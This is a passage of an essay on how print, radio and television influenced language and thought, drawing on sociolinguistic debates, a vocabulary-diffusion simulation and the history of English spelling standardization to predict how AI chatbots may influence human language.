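# What print, radio and television did to language and thought, and what that predicts about AI assistants

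## What it means for a medium to change how people speak or think

A medium such as print, radio or television influences language and thought when it changes how people write, speak and reason. The best-known claim is that broadcasting made everyone sound the same, because people copied the announcers and actors they heard at home every day and lost their regional speech. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, still dispute how far this happened. The same question now arises for AI assistants, which are chatbots and writing tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that run on large language models. These programs learn the patterns of a very large body of text and generate new text from them.

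The worry is older than broadcasting. In 1871 the phonetician A. J. Ellis complained that "the present facilities of communication" were destroying the old dialects of English (quoted in Sayers 2014, *The mediated innovation model*). Radio and television made the complaint more definite. Stuart-Smith, in *The view from the couch*, explains that it seemed plausible because very large numbers of dialect speakers could now hear the standard variety repeatedly at home, and observers assumed they would all look up to it.

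In *Talk the Talk?*, the linguist Jack Chambers gives examples of the popular view of how media affect speech, which he and many other linguists reject. The journalist Christopher Hitchens wrote in 1997 that national networks had done much to erode Piedmontese in Italy and Provençal in France. In a 1966 novel by Harold Horwood, the people of a Newfoundland fishing port learn almost "accentless" English from the radio. A 2025 column in UnHerd makes a similar claim, that young Britons take their accents from streaming television, YouTube and TikTok.

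AI assistants have reached a comparable public quickly. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, counts 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for the United States than a company's own count. It reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, and 38% of those with jobs use them for tasks at work. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* puts the total share of users at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so at least one adult in ten reads machine-written text without using a chatbot.

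### Levels of language and thought

A medium might change one level of language, such as spelling, vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation, and leave the others alone, so "did television change English?" is too broad a question to answer. Spelling is the simplest level to observe. Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both "soap" and "sope", and Milroy (2007) points out in *The Ideology of the Standard Language* that only convention makes the first right and the second wrong today. In vocabulary, a New Zealander might say "truck" where others say "lorry". In grammar, some speakers say "you was" where others say "you were". In pronunciation, some British speakers say "fink" for "think".

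Some features are hard to classify. People across the English-speaking world now introduce a quotation with "be like", as in "I was like, no way!" Sayers recounts that some linguists treat this as a fairly superficial borrowing, much like a new word, while others treat it as a change in the core grammar of reported speech. The classification matters because a medium may be able to pass on only some kinds of feature. The linguist Penelope Eckert asked which changes need the repeated exposure of regular conversation and which people can take "right off the shelf".

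Thought also has levels. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) treats language, perspective and reasoning as separate dimensions of human diversity. Perspective covers beliefs and values. For example, a person who watches a lot of crime drama might come to overestimate how common violent crime is. Reasoning is how a person reaches a conclusion. Faced with a job offer in another city, one person lists the pros and cons and weighs them, while another asks a cousin who made a similar move how it went. A medium that led everybody to write the list would have changed a habit of reasoning even if nobody's decision changed.

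The levels can also change independently. Two neighbours can share an opinion but speak different dialects, or defend opposite opinions in nearly identical prose. So evidence that a medium changed vocabulary is weak evidence that it changed accents, and even weaker evidence that it changed beliefs.

### Variants, uptake and homogenization

A variant is one of several ways to say or write the same thing. "Fishing" and "fishin'" are the standard classroom example. According to *Language Variation and Change*, a chapter of a university textbook from eCampusOntario, the same person uses both variants, with probabilities that depend on the type of word, the speaker and the listener. The chapter is cautious about counting synonyms as variants, since "jalopy" and "automobile" both mean a car but suggest different cars. Research on AI vocabulary is less strict. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language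 Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) treats "mug" and "cup" as variants, and "delve into" and "explore" are a similar pair. This looser usage is convenient, but a writer who switches from "explore" to "delve into" may also change the meaning slightly.

Standardization is the process by which one variety of a language becomes the shared norm. Milroy defines it as the imposition of uniformity, so where two variants exist, the standard admits only one. Either variant could serve, but in practice prestige and authority determine the choice. Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020) discuss the best-known account of the steps, by the linguist Einar Haugen. A community selects a norm, codifies it (in dictionaries and grammar books, for instance), comes to accept it, and elaborates it for more purposes, such as law, science and commerce. A standard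 can exist without everyone following it. Printed text comes close to uniformity, Milroy notes, while speech remains far more variable, and the standard language is partly an idea in people's heads. He adds that a standard may slow change. Uniformity between people and stability over time are different outcomes, and a medium could promote either.

Uptake is a rise in people's use of a particular variant after exposure to it. Internalization is stricter, because it requires people to use the variant in their own unassisted speech or writing. The distinction mattered little for television, since viewers had to remember a catchphrase to repeat it. With AI assistants, uptake can occur without internalization. A researcher can paste a paragraph containing "delve" into an article without adopting the word herself, and the word's count in published articles would still rise. Yakura and colleagues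 therefore study spontaneous speech, because people talking without a script can't paste in machine text.

Homogenization means that people come to differ less in how they write, speak or reason. The uptake of a new expression does not establish it. Suppose four colleagues all write "explore" in their reports, and then two of them start using a chatbot and switch to "delve into". The new expression has spread, but the office has become more varied because it now uses two expressions instead of one. If the other two also switch, uptake is complete and the office is exactly as uniform as it was at the start. But if the four had begun with "explore", "examine", "look into" and "investigate", and all had switched to "delve into", the differences between them would have shrunk. A graph of the rise of "delve into" could look much the same in all these cases, so a study of homogenization has to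 measure how common each variant is, not just the popular one.

Whether speech is becoming more uniform also depends on which speakers are compared. If "truck" arrives in a New Zealand town where everyone says "lorry", and half the town adopts it, the townspeople now differ more from one another and less from Americans. Someone looking only at the town would see speech becoming less uniform, while someone comparing the two countries would see the opposite. Speech can also become more uniform without any new form, when one of several old variants drops out of use.

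### How the four media differ

Print, radio, television and AI assistants differ in ways that could affect both the size of any influence and the way it works.

| Medium | Who produces the words | Can the user get a reply? | Does it edit the user's own text? | How many sources stand behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Authors, editors and printers; copies of an edition carry the same text | Rarely and slowly, as with letters to an editor | Only for people who publish, through editors and printers | Many authors and publishers |
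| Radio | Announcers, scriptwriters, guests | No, except for callers on air | No | A few national networks in many countries at first, more stations later |
| Television | Presenters, actors, scriptwriters, guests | No, with similar exceptions | No | Few channels at first, many channels and streaming services later |
| AI assistants | A language model, which composes a new reply each time | Yes, in writing or by voice | Yes, on request | A few companies, each serving a very large number of users |

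A printed book gives every reader the same sentences, whereas a chatbot words its answer afresh for each user, which Yakura and colleagues liken to oral retelling. But the chatbot's replies all come from one set of probabilities over words, so a million users who never see the same sentence can still see the same expressions, the ones the model uses most. Few such models are in wide use. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that, in the Pew survey, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini, 17% use Microsoft's Copilot and 6% use Claude. These assistants do not necessarily write alike, since rival models may have different habits and a company may replace its model several times a year.

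Chambers calls broadcasting a "one-way street" because the people on screen never converse with the viewer. A chatbot replies to what the user writes, as in ordinary conversation, but it is still an empirical question whether people adjust their language to a machine as they do to a person.

An AI assistant can replace the words in a user's own sentence, whereas a broadcast announcer could at most offer a model for listeners to imitate. This kind of editing is a large part of what people want from an assistant. According to Harvard's summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those writing requests involve changing or condensing existing text. The closest precedent is the copy editor or the printing house, which changed what authors published whether or not the authors changed their habits. Editing can therefore make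 texts more alike very quickly, even if their writers' habits remain as different as before.

For pronunciation, by contrast, radio and television were better placed to have an influence than chatbots, because they carried voices from the start, while a typed exchange with a chatbot carries no accent. Spoken use is growing, however. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an aggregator's digest of an interview with a ChatGPT product lead, reports 250 million weekly users of ChatGPT's voice features. That number includes dictation, which doesn't require hearing a synthetic voice, so it overstates how many people are listening to one.

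### Rival causes

Suppose television reaches a rural district, and thirty years later its young people speak more like people in the capital. Television may have caused the change, but several other things were probably happening in the same thirty years. To conclude that television was the cause, a researcher needs some idea of how those young people would have spoken without it.

The effect of a medium is hard to separate from that of schooling. Milroy notes that children learn to read and write in the standard language, and teachers correct them when they depart from it. Sayers attributes the retreat of British dialects from the late nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century to rising literacy and the influence of written Standard English. Researchers studying television can in principle compare people who had the same schooling but watched different amounts. The problem is harder for print,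 because schools taught from printed books and printed books gained readers through schools. It may make little sense to ask what effect either had without the other.

Migration brings speakers of different dialects into contact, and they may borrow from each other. It can also change a district's average speech without changing anyone's habits, because newcomers move in and others leave. Stuart-Smith lists increased social and geographical mobility after the Second World War among the factors that researchers consider alongside broadcasting. Households acquired television sets in the same decades, which makes the effects of television especially hard to separate from those of migration.

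New forms of speech often spread from a large city to smaller towns and then to villages through people who meet face to face, a process linguists call urban hierarchical diffusion. If broadcasters work from the same cities and use the local speech, a map of the change will fit face-to-face contact and broadcasting equally well as explanations.

Finally, the change may have begun before the medium arrived. Chambers makes this objection to Hitchens, arguing that the regional languages of Italy and France were in decline before the networks existed. A researcher cannot answer it without records from before the medium arrived. The same form may also have arisen independently in several places, or scriptwriters may have picked it up from the public.

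Studies of AI assistants face versions of all these problems. Universities teach their own formal style. A scientific journal's contributors may come from different countries than five years earlier. Users are also younger than non-users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults, and young people often lead changes in language with or without a new technology. A word may also have been gaining ground before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because models learn from human writing, a model may use that word often partly because people had begun to.

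A study can also miss an influence that exists. Someone who has never used a chatbot can pick up "delve into" from a colleague who uses one every day. If the phrase spreads to non-users this way, a comparison of users with non-users would find little difference.

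## Why many linguists doubted that broadcasting changes speech, and whether their reasons apply to chatbots

Other possible causes make it hard to prove that television changed anyone's speech. Many linguists argued that it was very unlikely to have changed pronunciation or grammar. The best-known sceptics include the British dialectologist Peter Trudgill, Chambers, and William Labov, an American pioneer of the statistical study of language variation. One of their reasons, that a television cannot answer the viewer, does not apply to chatbots.

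### The argument from conversation

The argument starts from accommodation, the tendency of people to adjust their speech toward that of the person they are talking with. In *Driving Forces in Linguistic Change*, Labov adopts the principle of Leonard Bloomfield, an American linguist writing in the 1930s, that every exchange leaves the two speakers' ways of talking slightly more alike. The effect of one conversation is too small to notice, but the effects of daily talk with the same people accumulate. Labov therefore expects groups in regular contact to converge and groups with little contact to diverge, and he looks for a special explanation when the opposite happens.

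The doubters also argued that accommodation needs a partner who responds, and a television does not respond. In *Diffusion, drift, and the irrelevance of media influence*, Trudgill (2014) wrote that "one does not interact verbally with the TV", a line that Sayers quotes in *Model answers* to dispute it. Following Labov, Trudgill added that diffusion, the spread of a variant from one community to another, depends purely on who talks most often with whom. On this view, someone in Newcastle could watch a London soap opera for years without starting to sound any more like a Londoner.

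The weak point is the claim that a responding partner is necessary. There is good reason to think that conversation makes people more alike, but that doesn't mean only conversation can. Chambers tries to support the stronger claim with three cases in which any influence of broadcasting should be obvious.

The first case is inner-city Philadelphia, where Labov observed that the dialect of African Americans was drifting further from other dialects, although its speakers heard standard American English for up to eight hours a day on television and at school. Heavy exposure is therefore not enough to make people's speech converge. It may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how fast the dialect would have diverged without television.

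Chambers's next example is uptalk, the habit of ending a statement with the rising pitch of a question, which reached nearly every English-speaking community within a few decades. He maintains that no newsreader on any national network used it, and that no sitcom or soap opera character used it regularly. If he is right, viewers cannot have learned it from television. But his claim covers the whole world, and he offers no count of broadcast speech to support it.

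His last case is Vincent, a hearing boy whose deaf parents signed to him. They encouraged him to watch television so that he would learn to speak, and at three he still could not. This is strong evidence that television cannot teach a first language, but weaker evidence that it cannot change how a teenager who already speaks English pronounces one consonant, since the teenager has much less to learn.

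The sceptics also think that broadcasters tend to follow the public. Labov and Chambers both cite the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, who studied first names. He found that in almost every case a celebrity's name was already becoming more popular, although many people assume that parents copy celebrities. Scriptwriters might likewise pick up a pronunciation after the public has.

These arguments leave room for television to have some influence on language. Chambers accepts that it spreads words and catchphrases, such as "punk'd" (tricked), from the MTV series "Punk'd". He also accepts that hearing admired people use the standard variety may make it more acceptable. Trudgill suggested in the 1980s that London-based programmes might be part of a "softening-up process" that prepared viewers to say "fink" for "think", though he did not think they caused the change. The dispute is therefore mainly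 about whether television changes sounds and grammar.

### Changes "off the shelf" and changes that need long contact

Lesley Milroy (not the Milroy cited earlier on standardization) built on Eckert's question about which changes people can take "off the shelf" by contrasting them with changes "under the counter", which, as Sayers explains, people acquire only through prolonged contact in close social networks. People can take words off the shelf, but not whole vowel systems. For instance, New Zealanders have adopted the American "flashlight" in place of "torch", while New Zealand and American vowels have continued to diverge.

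Vowels are harder to borrow because they depend on each other. Labov describes five vowels moving in a chain in the American cities around the Great Lakes. Before the vowel of "cat" moved, listeners might misunderstand a "cot" that sounded too much like "cat", and a misunderstood pronunciation would not affect their idea of how "cot" normally sounds. Once the vowel of "cat" had moved away, they understood the same pronunciation correctly, and it shifted their idea of a normal "cot". Someone who copied just one of these vowels from a broadcast would not have acquired the whole system.

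This mechanism does not require the listener to reply. The argument that vowel systems need personal contact to spread seems to rest instead on how children learn. Labov holds that children acquire a dialect faithfully from the people around them, whereas adults who pick up a form from elsewhere reproduce it with varying precision.

Lesley Milroy counts some consonant changes as "off the shelf", meaning that speakers can pick them up without regular interaction. Examples are "fink" for "think" and the loss of a distinct "l" in words like "milk". Both spread quickly through British cities, and Stuart-Smith notes that researchers found them among working-class adolescents in Norwich who had no apparent opportunity to talk with Londoners. Milroy argues that a commuter with a few casual contacts can carry such forms. Trudgill argues that similar changes arise independently in several places because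 the varieties of English share the same underlying tendencies. Television could have played a part under either explanation, though neither requires it.

The distinction is useful only if linguists can classify a change before they know how it spread. If they call a feature superficial because it spread far, then the claim that superficial features spread far is circular.

### The case of "be like"

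The use of "be like" to introduce a quotation is a good test because it spread very far and arguably belongs to grammar, since learners must pick up its rules along with the words. Speakers say "He was like, 'I'm coming'", but linguists have not found them saying "He was like that he was coming". In *words that shouldn't be?*, Wolfram recalls that the form was largely confined to Southern California 25 years earlier and had since spread throughout the English-speaking world. He does not attribute its spread to the media.

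The best record of its arrival comes from Philadelphia, where university students recorded interviews in the city's neighbourhoods from 1973 to 2012. Labov (2018), in *The role of the Avant Garde in linguistic diffusion*, found the first use in 1979. From then until 1982, only eleven speakers used it, for a total of 18 times. Most were young adults, and several were unusually well connected. One was a hairdresser who talked with clients all day, and another was a jazz musician who toured abroad. Adolescents took it up from about 1990, and some used it for almost every quotation. Over the whole period, Labov (2016) counted 705 examples among 3,129 verbs of quotation, and no speaker over 60 used it more than occasionally.

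This pattern fits the sceptical account well. Adults with outside contacts bring in a new form, and the next generation uses it far more. But only 18 examples support the first stage, and the interviews show who used the form early, not where they heard it. Even a hairdresser with many acquaintances may have heard it on television.

Contact is a less convincing explanation across oceans. According to Labov, "be like" was about to overtake "say" among speakers born around 1965 in Ontario and in Victoria, Canada, and around 1970 in Philadelphia and in Perth, Australia. In Glasgow, the linguist Ronald Macaulay found in 2001 that "be like" made up 55% of the verbs middle-class girls used to introduce quotations, but none of those used by working-class boys. He thought it unlikely that the girls had learned it directly from young Americans, and suggested that films might have contributed. Sali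 Tagliamonte and her colleagues considered and rejected youth culture and tourism as explanations, and concluded in 2016 that the form had developed in parallel in several cities at once, in a way nobody could have predicted.

Media influence also has problems as an explanation. Frank Zappa's song "Valley Girl" put "She's like, Oh my God" on the radio in 1982, three years after this use of "like" was first recorded in Philadelphia. Other researchers compared scripted programmes with ordinary talk and found that the two introduced quotations in very different ways. Sayers criticizes several studies for inferring media influence from distance alone, without data on what speakers watched.

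The most plausible reading may be that of Isabelle Buchstaller and Alexandra D'Arcy, who compared recordings from the United States, Britain and New Zealand. They concluded that "be like" had spread between countries, but that each community developed most of its uses locally. If so, speakers picked up "be like" partly as a ready-made phrase, and its spread is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it first appears. It still casts doubt on the idea that grammatical features spread only through long personal contact.

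### Replies from the 2014 debate

In 2014 the *Journal of Sociolinguistics* published Sayers's article on media influence with six responses, including Trudgill's. Sayers proposed a "mediated innovation model", which sets out the evidence a researcher needs but doesn't try to explain why speech changes. It separates two steps by which media might spread a form: in "mediation", a form used in one community gets into films and programmes, and in "broadcast", viewers elsewhere adopt it. To show that both steps happened, a researcher has to record speech in both communities and the language of the programmes, and find out how particular viewers engage with what they watch. Most studies of "be like" had only the recordings of speech.

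Sayers uses parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of relationship with a media figure, to explain why viewers might adopt anything from a person who cannot hear them. Someone who follows a soap opera for years may care about its characters and argue about them with friends. Research on audiences suggests that such relationships are strongest for people with little social contact. In *Model answers*, Sayers agrees with Trudgill that viewers don't talk with their televisions, but argues that parasocial interaction seems to have some of the mental features of conversation and, in some instances, similar effects. He relies on a study of Glasgow teenagers that linked their use of London consonants to emotional involvement in the soap opera *EastEnders*, not to exposure alone.

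This reply changes the claim about television. If influence depends on viewers' involvement, hours of viewing are a poor measure of it, and Labov's Philadelphians, who may have cared little for the newsreaders they heard, are no longer a counterexample. The new claim is also harder to refute than the original, because its defenders can explain any failure to find an effect by saying the viewers were not involved enough. Testing it requires an independent measure of involvement, taken before anyone looks at the speech.

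The Danish linguist Tore Kristiansen thinks broadcasting mainly influences people's values. He argues that Danish media promote Copenhagen speech as the best, or the most modern, way to talk, and that young people elsewhere then abandon their local dialects. *The macro-level social meanings of late-modern Danish accents* (2009) sets out the supporting hypotheses that Danes hold two sets of values about accents, one conscious and one subconscious, that the subconscious set governs how their speech changes, and that Copenhagen is the only place in the country that sets a norm. Researchers tested these hypotheses on pupils aged 15 and 16 in five towns. On this account, a pupil can learn the Copenhagen forms from classmates but want to use them partly because of television.

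In *Beyond 'media influence'*, Androutsopoulos (2014) also objects to treating influence as a matter of exposure. He notes that many studies measure how much television people watch but never examine the language on it, and that others bring in the media only to explain a change they have already found. He treats the media as one of the places where language varies and changes, rather than as an outside force acting on speech.

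Chambers is closer to Kristiansen than his tone suggests, since he also allows that television can make a variety more acceptable. They disagree about whether attitudes drive change or merely accompany it. Labov has some evidence that speech can change without attitudes driving it. In Philadelphia, the vowel of "south" and "down" was moving forward in the mouth. The working class led the change, and the upper class lagged behind but was changing at the same rate. Labov finds it inconceivable that upper-class children were trying to sound working-class. If he is right, people can converge on a way of speaking without wanting to resemble those who started it.

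### Which premises hold for chatbots

The premise that the medium does not respond is false for AI assistants. If accommodation requires only a responsive partner, users should accommodate to chatbots even though viewers could not accommodate to television.

However, the sceptics may have meant that a reply is not enough and that speech changes only through contact with other people. Chambers writes that changes pass between peers who meet face to face and that "it takes real people to make an impression". Television offers neither a reply nor a person in the room, so viewers' failure to copy it could never show which absence mattered. Chatbots reply but are not people, so researchers can use them to study the two factors separately.

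Another objection is that users may not identify with a chatbot. People often adopt a group's way of speaking because they want to belong to it, and chatbots are not a group that users can join. This objection is serious if Kristiansen is right about values, but much less so if Labov is right that convergence is largely automatic. Yakura and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that people adopt a chatbot's words because those words seem articulate and authoritative. A student might borrow "delve" for the same reason she would borrow a phrase from a textbook, without identifying with the source.

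Most exchanges with chatbots are typed and carry no accent, so they have little bearing on the sceptics' central claim, which is about pronunciation. Typed exchanges can still influence speech, though. Yakura and colleagues found in an experiment that participants later used words from a typed chat when speaking.

The sceptics already accepted that television spreads vocabulary, so evidence that people have adopted words from ChatGPT would not refute them. People can pick up "delve" without a conversation, just as they could "punk'd". If people adopted words from chatbots faster than from television, or kept them longer, that would suggest that a chatbot's ability to reply makes a difference. A new grammatical habit, or a changed accent among people who use voice assistants, would challenge the sceptics more seriously.

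Accommodation to a chatbot would also be mostly one-sided. When two people talk, each shifts their speech a little toward the other's. A chatbot may echo a user's wording within a conversation, but the underlying model generally doesn't change until the company updates it. If users do accommodate, millions of them will be shifting their speech toward that of the same few models.

### Reweighting what people meet

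A theory can explain how chatbots influence language without treating them as conversational partners. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) starts from the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's picture of a language as a pool of variants contributed by all its speakers. Each speaker encounters only part of the pool and builds a personal way of speaking by selecting from those variants. The language changes when many people's selections shift in the same direction.

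Han places language models one step before this selection. A model learns from text by a very large number of people, its developers' further training changes how often it produces each variant, and users then read the altered mixture in its answers. Han calls the model a "distributional mediator" and expresses its effect as a change in the probability that a speaker meets variant f. This probability is P(f | E) given the speaker's ordinary surroundings E. Adding the model's output M gives P(f | E, M), which may differ.

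Suppose that in a month someone reads "explore" 70 times, "look into" 25 times and "delve into" 5 times. An assistant then adds 50 uses of "explore", 10 of "look into" and 40 of "delve into". The share of "delve into" rises from 5% to 22.5%. The reader still chooses which phrase to use, but from a different mixture. The mixture is also more even than before, so adopting an assistant's words doesn't necessarily make language more uniform. Han also distinguishes adoption from homogenization.

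Han does not expect speakers to follow the mixture automatically. People may adopt a favoured form and stop noticing it, or their existing habits may keep it out. They may also adopt it, recognize it as typical of AI and then avoid it, which is one possible reason for the rise and fall of "delve". Allowing for all these responses makes the account realistic, but it also makes it compatible with almost any outcome unless a researcher specifies in advance which forms speakers will adopt and which they will avoid.

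Yakura and colleagues use a simulation called a noisy voter model to illustrate how far such an influence could spread beyond the people who use chatbots. The model has 2,000 imaginary speakers, each linked to about six neighbours and each preferring one of two synonyms. At the start, 10% prefer the synonym being tracked. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker usually copies the preference of a randomly chosen neighbour. About once in 200 steps, the speaker instead picks afresh, with a 10% chance of choosing the tracked synonym, which stops the population from settling permanently on one word.

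After 100 rounds, the researchers add a hub that always uses the variant. They link it to between 0.5% and 10% of the population, or 10 to 200 speakers, and run the simulation for another 300 rounds. For comparison, they replace the hub with an ordinary speaker who has six links and also always uses the variant. Averaged over 50 runs, the hub raises use of the variant much more than the ordinary speaker does, even among people with no direct link to the hub.

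The simulation shows how a few companies could influence the speech of people who never open a chatbot. It cannot show that they do, because it assumes that speakers linked to the hub copy it as readily as they copy a human neighbour, about one time in seven. Under the same assumption a television network would also be a powerful hub, but the sceptics deny that viewers copy television as they copy their friends. The simulation also leaves out updates to the hub and speakers who avoid a word because it sounds like AI. It does suggest that the face-to-face copying the sceptics emphasise may help spread a chatbot's words once some users have adopted them, as Labov's hairdresser may have helped spread "be like".

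### Predictions

These arguments lead to five predictions that evidence could bear out or contradict. The last three draw on a list of Han's.

1. If the sceptics are right about television, viewers' pronunciation and grammar should depend on the people they talk to, and watching more television, or caring more about it, should make no difference. A link with viewing that remains after researchers account for personal contacts would count against them.
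2. If a reply is what matters, people should pick up more from a partner who answers them than from a recording of the same words, and about as much from a chatbot as from a person. Much weaker uptake from the chatbot would suggest that the partner has to be human.
3. The words that a model favours most should increase most in people's unassisted speech, and the increase should begin after the model's release. Vocabulary should change before grammar, and typed exchanges should leave accents alone.
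4. When an updated model stops favouring a word, people's use of it should fall after a delay, especially among heavy users. If people are avoiding the word because they associate it with AI, its use should fall even where models still produce it.
5. Where a model's language is less varied than people's own, long use should reduce the differences between users as well as making the favoured words more common. The prediction fails if those words spread and people remain as different as before.

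## Written records from the age of print: how spelling and grammar became uniform

The changes predicted from chatbots have barely begun, but English spelling became uniform long ago, and enough writing survives from each stage to show how it happened. When William Caxton set up England's first printing press in 1476, writers spelled many common words in several ways. About two centuries later, printed English looked much as it does now. Historians of the language agree on this outline but dispute how much of the change printers caused.

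English spelling was extremely varied at first. An atlas of late medieval English lists 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and more than 500 of "through", according to *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025). Many of these forms were regional, but individual writers also varied their spelling. Berg and Aronoff, in *Self-organization in the spelling of English suffixes*, cite a count showing that Queen Elizabeth I used 1,389 different words in her surviving letters and spelled only 707 of them the same way every time. Her spelling wasn't random, though, since most of the other words had just two spellings.

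### How fast variation fell

Baron, Rayson and Archer, in *Word frequency and key word statistics in historical corpus linguistics*, sampled six collections of texts decade by decade from 1410 to 1799. Their program counted every word missing from a modern word list as a variant spelling. The share of these words fell throughout the period, more slowly from about 1700. The counts are approximate, because the program misses old spellings that match other modern words, such as "bee" for "be", and wrongly counts names, Latin passages and obsolete words such as "howbeit". The researchers therefore also used two small samples checked by hand.

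*Early Modern Medicine in Manuscript and Print* (Tyrkkö, 2020) provides the most useful comparison for judging the role of printers. It compares 124 printed medical books from 1500 to 1700 with ten handwritten ones by similar authors. The table combines its estimates with the hand-checked samples and with an earlier researcher's count of newspaper words, reported in *Dealing with Spelling Variation in Early Modern English Texts* (Baron, 2011). The texts and methods differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

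| Date | Texts | Words not in modern spelling |
|---|---|---|
| About 1550 | Medical books and manuscripts | 30–35% in both |
| 1623 | First collected edition of Shakespeare's plays | 24%, checked by hand |
| 1641–44 | Pamphlets on trade, law and science | 10%, checked by hand |
| About 1650 | Medical books | 5% |
| About 1650 | Medical manuscripts | 22–23% |
| 1670–1709 | Newspapers | 4.7%, including some valid words the software did not know |
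| 1770–99 | Newspapers | 2.9%, with the same caution |

A writer can spell a word consistently without spelling it the modern way. "Euery" was the normal spelling of "every" throughout the sixteenth century, but the software would count each example as non-standard, even in a book that used no other spelling. Tichý's *Kvantitativní analýza ortografické variability v Korpusu rané anglické korespondence* avoids this problem by measuring how hard it is to predict a writer's spelling. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₁₀ p, where p is the share of a word's uses that take a given spelling. A word with one spelling scores 0, and a word with two equally common spellings scores 0.30. In letters from 1500 to 1509, "other" had four spellings, but 39 of its 43 uses had the same one, so it scores only 0.18. Tichý averaged the scores of common words, giving more weight to the most frequent. The average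 fell, though unevenly, in letters from 1410 to 1680, so writers' spelling was becoming more consistent as well as more modern.

A word's spelling could become less uniform before it became more so, as happened with "air". In the medical texts, "ayre" was the only form until 1550. "Aire" then became the usual spelling, but "ayre" was still in use alongside it in 1600. Around 1660, "air" replaced "aire".

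Other patterns changed at other times. Spellings such as "parte" and "hurte" vanished from the printed medical books around 1600. The ending "-ver" overtook "-uer" in about 1625, and "-ity" overtook "-tie" in about 1645. "Confirm" replaced "confirme" only after 1650. *Standardising English Spelling* (Condorelli, 2022) concludes that standardization consisted of several large regularizations, and that its history is largely one of individual spellings. It criticizes older histories for describing a single, gradual movement from disorder to regularity.

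### Who made spelling uniform?

Rutkowska's *Orthographic regularization in Early Modern English printed books* describes a long dispute over whether to credit printers, or spelling reformers and dictionary makers, with regularizing English spelling. Some histories give government scribes an earlier role, and schoolmasters are also plausible candidates. Timing can help separate these explanations, since a rule cannot have caused a change that came before it. Comparing print with handwriting also helps. If schooling drove the change, educated people's handwriting should have become regular along with print, but if printers drove it, print should have changed first.

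One explanation of Standard English is that royal clerks had developed a fairly consistent written English by the fifteenth century, which Caxton then adopted. Wright, introducing the work of nineteen historical linguists, argues that the textbook explanations of where Standard English came from are wrong. The varied spelling in Caxton's books is also hard to reconcile with a ready-made standard. Shute (2017), in *A quantitative study of spelling variation in William Caxton's printed texts*, found that the printing process had no influence on this spelling. She looked for the explanation in the habits of the compositor, who set the type, and of the scribes who wrote out the text he copied. At first, then, the press reproduced the varied spelling of manuscripts in many copies.

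Scribes may still have contributed in a more general way. Tichý found that, from about 1470, letters that scribes wrote down varied less in spelling than letters that senders wrote themselves. People who write for a living seem to develop regular spelling habits even without a press.

The use of "u" and "v" provides a test of the reformers' influence. Medieval scribes and early printers put "v" at the start of a word and "u" elsewhere, whatever the sound, so they wrote "vpon" and "euery". Rutkowska traced this rule through twelve editions of *The Schoole of Vertue*, a children's book of good manners, printed between 1557 and 1687. The rule has no exceptions in the editions up to 1621. In the 1626 edition, the passages in roman type follow the modern rule apart from one error, while those in blackletter mostly keep the old one. By 1640 the whole book follows the modern rule.

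The reformer John Hart recommended the modern rule in 1551, but printers ignored it, even in his own books of 1569 and 1570. Charles Butler stated the rule again in 1633. Printing houses generally adopted it soon afterwards, so Rutkowska thinks his advice became authoritative. Butler may have sped up the change, but it began before he published. The printer of the 1626 edition had already started to apply the rule, and "-ver" had already overtaken "-uer" in Tyrkkö's medical texts.

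Rutkowska also found evidence that the reformer Hart may have influenced the printer Henry Denham. Hart's books rarely use "y" in the middle of a word. Denham printed one of them in 1570, and his 1582 edition of the children's manual avoids this "y" almost completely, even using "praier" for "prayer", a spelling that English did not keep.

Dictionaries came too late to explain most of the change. Printed spelling had been largely regular for more than half a century when Johnson published his dictionary in 1755. Smaller dictionaries had appeared from 1604, but their compilers seem to have followed the printers, at least on "u" and "v". Dictionaries could still have kept already settled spellings from drifting.

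Comparing print with handwriting gives some evidence that schoolmasters were not the main cause of uniform spelling. Around 1550, Tyrkkö's printed and handwritten texts were about equally far from modern spelling. A century later, the handwritten texts had more than four times as many non-standard spellings as the printed ones. This gap is hard to explain by when people were schooled, because many compositors, like the manuscript writers, had learned to spell decades earlier. The evidence is thin, though, because Tyrkkö had only ten manuscripts and could date some of them only to a century.

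Printers are the most likely cause of uniform printed spelling. Nearly all important English printing took place in London, much of it around St Paul's Churchyard, where printers knew one another and saw one another's books. Tyrkkö found no obvious outlier in spelling among nearly 100 printing houses. Printers also had a commercial motive, because compositors could set regular spelling faster than each author's personal system. Their trade body, the Stationers' Company, made no formal rules about spelling, so printers probably copied one another. This is inferred from the uniform result, because nobody has been able to trace the changes to particular houses.

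Imitation among printers does not explain why one spelling won over another, since it could have spread "nervis" as easily as "nervous". Berg and Aronoff argue that competing spellings settled into separate uses without any authority directing the process. The ending "-ous", for example, came to mark adjectives, while nouns with the same final sound, such as "service" and "tennis", took other spellings. Printers could still have played a large role by reducing the number of variants, while the structure of the language favoured some over others. *Standardising English Spelling* similarly describes the press as a bridge between handwriting and mass production, and argues that it did not cause change on its own.

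### From the workshop to the classroom

Printers influenced ordinary writers in several steps, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others. An author brought a manuscript in his own spelling to a printing house. Compositors set it in the forms they were used to, and a corrector often silently changed the author's language as well. Prominent authors could sometimes keep their own spellings, but most texts became more alike in the process. The medical books are good evidence for this step, though the best evidence would be a comparison of many authors' manuscripts with the books printed from them.

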